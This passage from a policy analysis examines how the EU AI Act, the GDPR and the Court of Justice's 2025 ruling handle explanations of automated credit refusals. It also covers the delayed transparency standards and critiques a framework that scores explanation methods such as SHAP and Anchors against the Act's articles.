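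Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) take the opposing view in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They argue that rules forcing companies to disclose how an opaque model reaches its results implicitly require explanation methods. Panigutti and colleagues analysed the Commission's proposal, before the right to an explanation in Article 86 was added during the negotiations. A lender that automatically refuses every applicant who scores above 0.5 can't state the main elements of a refusal without knowing what raised the score.

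Even so, the lender could meet that duty without SHAP. If its model is as simple as the toy formula, the lender can read the reasons off the formula. If a loan officer makes the decision and the score is only one of several things she considers, some of the main elements of the decision are her own reasons, which no analysis of the model would reveal. The Act seems to require a result, and whether a lender needs an explanation method to achieve it depends on the model and how the lender uses the model.

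Others doubt that explanation methods can provide what the law requires. In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues described a "transparency gap": the Act treats transparency as a means to accountability and the protection of rights, while researchers on explainable AI tend to treat it as an end and concentrate on properties of the algorithm. In *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), Fresz and colleagues compared several areas of European law and concluded that each requires explanations with different properties. They think existing methods don't fully provide these properties, and that correctness is one of the main weaknesses. So a lender that installs SHAP has not necessarily complied, even if the Act implicitly requires some explanation method.

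### What the Court of Justice added

The applicant may already have a claim under an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of that phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different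 result could be sufficient.

That suggestion describes something close to a counterfactual explanation. The toy lender could satisfy it by writing, "We would have accepted you if you had had neither a missed payment nor high debt." Printing only the formula for the refusal score would probably be unlawful, even if the formula is faithful. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude the kind of justification that the ISO/IEC draft accepts, in which the stated grounds are sufficient for the decision but may have played no part in it.

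The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by declaring its model a trade secret. The company has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. An assessor could work under a similar arrangement, with full access to the model and a duty not to publish it.

The ruling doesn't set a test, though. It leaves open how many variations a letter must cover, how often the stated variations may be wrong, and how many applicants must understand them. It also covers only fully automated decisions, although the Court had read this condition broadly in an earlier case, treating a credit agency's score as a decision in itself if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further because it includes decisions that people base on a system's output, but it applies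 only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. An applicant refused by a machine would therefore normally rely on the GDPR, while one refused by a loan officer who had looked at a score would rely on the AI Act.

### Who checks

For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. This isn't certification as defined for reliability and code quality, because no independent body has stated that the system meets the requirements.

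Outside bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, assess a minority of systems. They assess AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU law, such as many medical devices. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, which examines the documentation, can demand further tests and, as a last resort, can get access to the model. Its certificate lasts at most four years for biometric systems and five for AI in regulated products.

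A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which could be a problem for a supplier that retrains its model every few months. But for systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider set out at the first assessment, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them. A supplier might declare that it will retrain on new loan records every quarter, keep the same features, and rerun a fixed set of tests on the explanations each time. This exemption is an improvement on certificates for maintainable code, which each cover one named version.

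Neither procedure covers the letter the applicant receives. Conformity assessment covers the provider's duties, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, but it is the lender who must explain a refusal. An outside body could assess the system thoroughly and issue a valid certificate without seeing any explanation the lender sent to a customer.

National market surveillance authorities, which for lenders are normally the financial supervisors, can check compliance afterwards by demanding documentation, data and, in some circumstances, source code. They can order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. Providers and deployers who breach their main obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An applicant who gets a poor explanation can complain to the authority, but she has to notice that it is poor. If her letter mentions only the missed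 payment, she has no obvious reason to suspect that clearing it wouldn't help.

### The standard that is still missing

The Act's drafters expected standards to turn phrases such as "sufficiently transparent" into requirements engineers can test. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission points out that this shifts the burden of proof to any authority that disputes conformity. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including transparency, human oversight, logging, accuracy and conformity assessment.

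The work is more than a year and a half late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the August one that the Commission set when it revised the request in June 2025.

The rules on explanations were originally part of a larger document. In February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), a single draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight. It was Part 1 of prEN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The committee then divided it in stages. On 11 March the Serbian standards institute registered a separate part on transparency and human oversight together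 (ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)). By the summer those two subjects had parted as well, leaving three documents:

- **Part 1, logging.** CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May 2026.
- **Part 2, transparency.** This was still a draft on 3 November, when the German engineering association published VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).
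- **Part 3, human oversight.** The public could comment on the draft until 7 October, as the German standards body's catalogue shows (DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026)).

Part 2 matters most for explanations, but its public description is very general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems" in any sector. The word "requirements" is encouraging, since ISO/IEC's specification on explainability contains none, but the description doesn't mention explanations, tests or pass marks. Part 2 is also intended mainly for providers, the organisations that place systems on the market, rather than for the lenders who write to applicants.

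The logging part suggests what form the transparency part may take. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers identifying events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and writing the technical documentation and instructions for use. An annex relates the standard to the Act's requirements. If the transparency part follows this pattern, it will mostly specify what providers should record and disclose. A provider could then earn the presumption of conformity with Article 13 without anyone testing an explanation, much as it could satisfy ETSI's list of documents.

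An assessor who wants to rerun past refusals needs the applicants' data as well as the decisions, so the logging part could still help her. However, the draft has a heading for input data only in its clause on remote biometric identification. The minimum log may therefore not be enough for a lender that wants others to be able to check its refusal letters.

### One finished standard and two new dates

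Only one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286, has gained legal effect so far. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to design, document and monitor its systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17, which requires such procedures. The standard can supply evidence only about a provider's procedures for explanations, so a provider could follow it and still approve misleading explanations.

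The history of EN 18286 suggests how long the transparency part may take. ETUC reports that national members rejected the quality-management draft and sent in 1,288 comments in the vote that closed at the end of January 2026. CEN and CENELEC revised the draft and adopted it on 12 July. On 14 October, eight and a half months after the vote closed, it became applicable as a harmonised standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

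The delays have already changed the law. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than expected. This amending regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the rules for Annex III systems such as credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 13. Most of the disclosure duties in Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026, so the right of EU residents to know that they are talking to a machine applies well before the rules on making its decisions interpretable.

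If the transparency part moves at the same speed as the quality-management standard, its vote must close by about mid-March 2027 for the part to take effect by 2 December. That is possible, but it would leave little time if another draft were rejected. Without the standard, providers will still have to comply with Article 13, but each will have to work out for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means. The Commission could also write its own common specifications as a substitute.

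People outside the committees can't easily influence the standards. ETUC notes that ongoing standards projects are confidential, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for a copy of the human-oversight draft. In May 2025 someone asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and the minutes of the working group that handles quality and risk management. The request led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for explanations because choosing a pass mark is a largely non-technical decision about how many applicants may misunderstand their letters.

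### Turning the articles into scores

In the meantime, Sovrano and colleagues have tried to calculate how well existing explanation methods fit each provision. They reviewed 30 surveys that together cover more than 100 methods and kept the ten that at least ten of the surveys cited. Their calculation has four steps:

1. A legal expert translates each provision into properties of an explanation. For Article 86, the explanation must include only features that influenced the output, miss none that did, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be short. It must also partly resist manipulation.
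2. Each property gets a weight λ, which is 1 if it is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required.
3. The researchers rate each method from 1 to 5 on each property and divide the rating by five. They group the properties into faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and take a weighted average within each group: the sum of λ × rating / 5, divided by the sum of λ.
4. The compliance score is the plain average of the groups that the provision requires. Methods of the wrong kind drop out beforehand. Article 86 concerns individual decisions, for example, so a method that only charts average effects across all applicants isn't eligible.

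For Article 86, for example, the rule-based method Anchors scores 0.68, the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It gets 4 for avoiding irrelevant features and 3 for not missing relevant ones, so its faithfulness is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. It gets only 1 for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which counts half as much, so its robustness is (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. Its rules are very short, so it gets the full 1 for complexity.

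The table shows the formula applied to six of the methods. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules. CEM looks for the smallest set of features sufficient for the output, and for features that must be absent to produce it. DiCE produces counterfactuals.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
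| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranks first for the other provisions, scoring 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.76 for Article 11. Sovrano and colleagues list RuleSHAP third for Article 86, but it ties with CEM and DiCE, and all three score within about 0.01 of Anchors.

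Translating the law into properties is the most useful part of the work. It gives lawyers and engineers a list to debate and shows that an explanation may suit one provision but not another. For example, Article 86 calls for short explanations of single decisions, while Article 11 calls for detailed documentation of the whole model.

The scores are much less convincing, mainly because of the ratings. ChatGPT produced the first set, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one after reading the literature on each method. They gave SHAP the maximum rating for including only features that matter, yet SHAP assigned 0.3 to our applicant's missed payment, although removing it would not have changed her score. Rating SHAP 3 instead of 5 on both faithfulness properties, with everything else unchanged, would give it 0.67 and put Anchors first. The rankings held in their sensitivity test, but they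 varied only the legal weights, by up to 0.2, and not the ratings.

Averaging also lets a method rank highly despite a poor rating on a mandatory property. Stability is mandatory for Article 86 on the paper's own reading, and Anchors has the lowest possible rating for it, but its short rules lift it to second place. If a method needed at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would pass, out of nine eligible methods. A certifier would need minimums like these because strength on one property shouldn't make up for failure on a mandatory one.

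A more fundamental problem is that the framework scores methods rather than individual explanations. The toy lender's two SHAP calculations put different facts first, yet both would get 0.80. The framework also leaves out how a company presents an explanation, on the ground that the law mainly concerns content and reasonable clarity. But Article 86 requires "clear" explanations, and Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi found that people misread SHAP values. The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which DiCE is designed to do and SHAP isn't.

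Sovrano and colleagues intend the scores to help engineers choose promising methods, which is a fair use, and they warn that the scores do not prove compliance. But they also write that a score can be read as "a percentage of regulatory alignment", which could encourage a supplier to advertise its product as 80% compliant. Even a method with the lowest rating on every property would score 20%.

### How far the Act meets the five conditions

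The Act's greatest strength is the authority it gives regulators. They can inspect a model, fine its provider and take the model off the market, which gives them more power than any of the voluntary schemes has, although they normally act only after the system is in use.

The Act only partly defines explanation quality. Article 13 names an audience (deployers) and a purpose (interpreting the output and using it appropriately), which is more than many definitions of explainability do. Article 86 names another audience and says what the explanation must cover. But "sufficiently", "meaningful" and "main elements" are as open to interpretation as "principal reasons" is in US credit law. For the toy lender, the main elements could be the missed payment and the high debt, or all three facts. The Act provides no measurement or pass mark for any of this. It also does little to prevent gaming, because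 most providers choose and mark their own tests.

Arguably, these gaps are deliberate and make the Act better. The same articles have to cover a credit score, an exam-marking system and an AI component in a medical device, and no single test of explanations would suit all three. Since the 1980s, EU product law has set general requirements in legislation and left technical detail to standards, which experts can revise without new negotiations in Parliament. If legislators had written a particular method into the Act in 2021, they might well have picked SHAP. Every lender in the EU would then have had to use a method that, in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, predicted the effect of small changes about as well as guessing.

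This is a good argument against naming a method or metric in the law, but it doesn't justify leaving out what an explanation should achieve. The Court of Justice described such a result in one sentence, without mentioning any technique, when it suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the outcome. Legislators could have done the same, for instance by requiring that a refused applicant can tell which changes would have reversed the decision. An assessor could test that with existing methods.

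The argument for open wording also depends on a standard supplying the detail. The transparency part of prEN 18229 could still do so, if its drafters require providers to test explanations on the people who have to use them. If the drafters require only documents, a provider can show conformity with Article 13 without anyone testing the quality of its explanations, and the authorities will have to presume that it complies.
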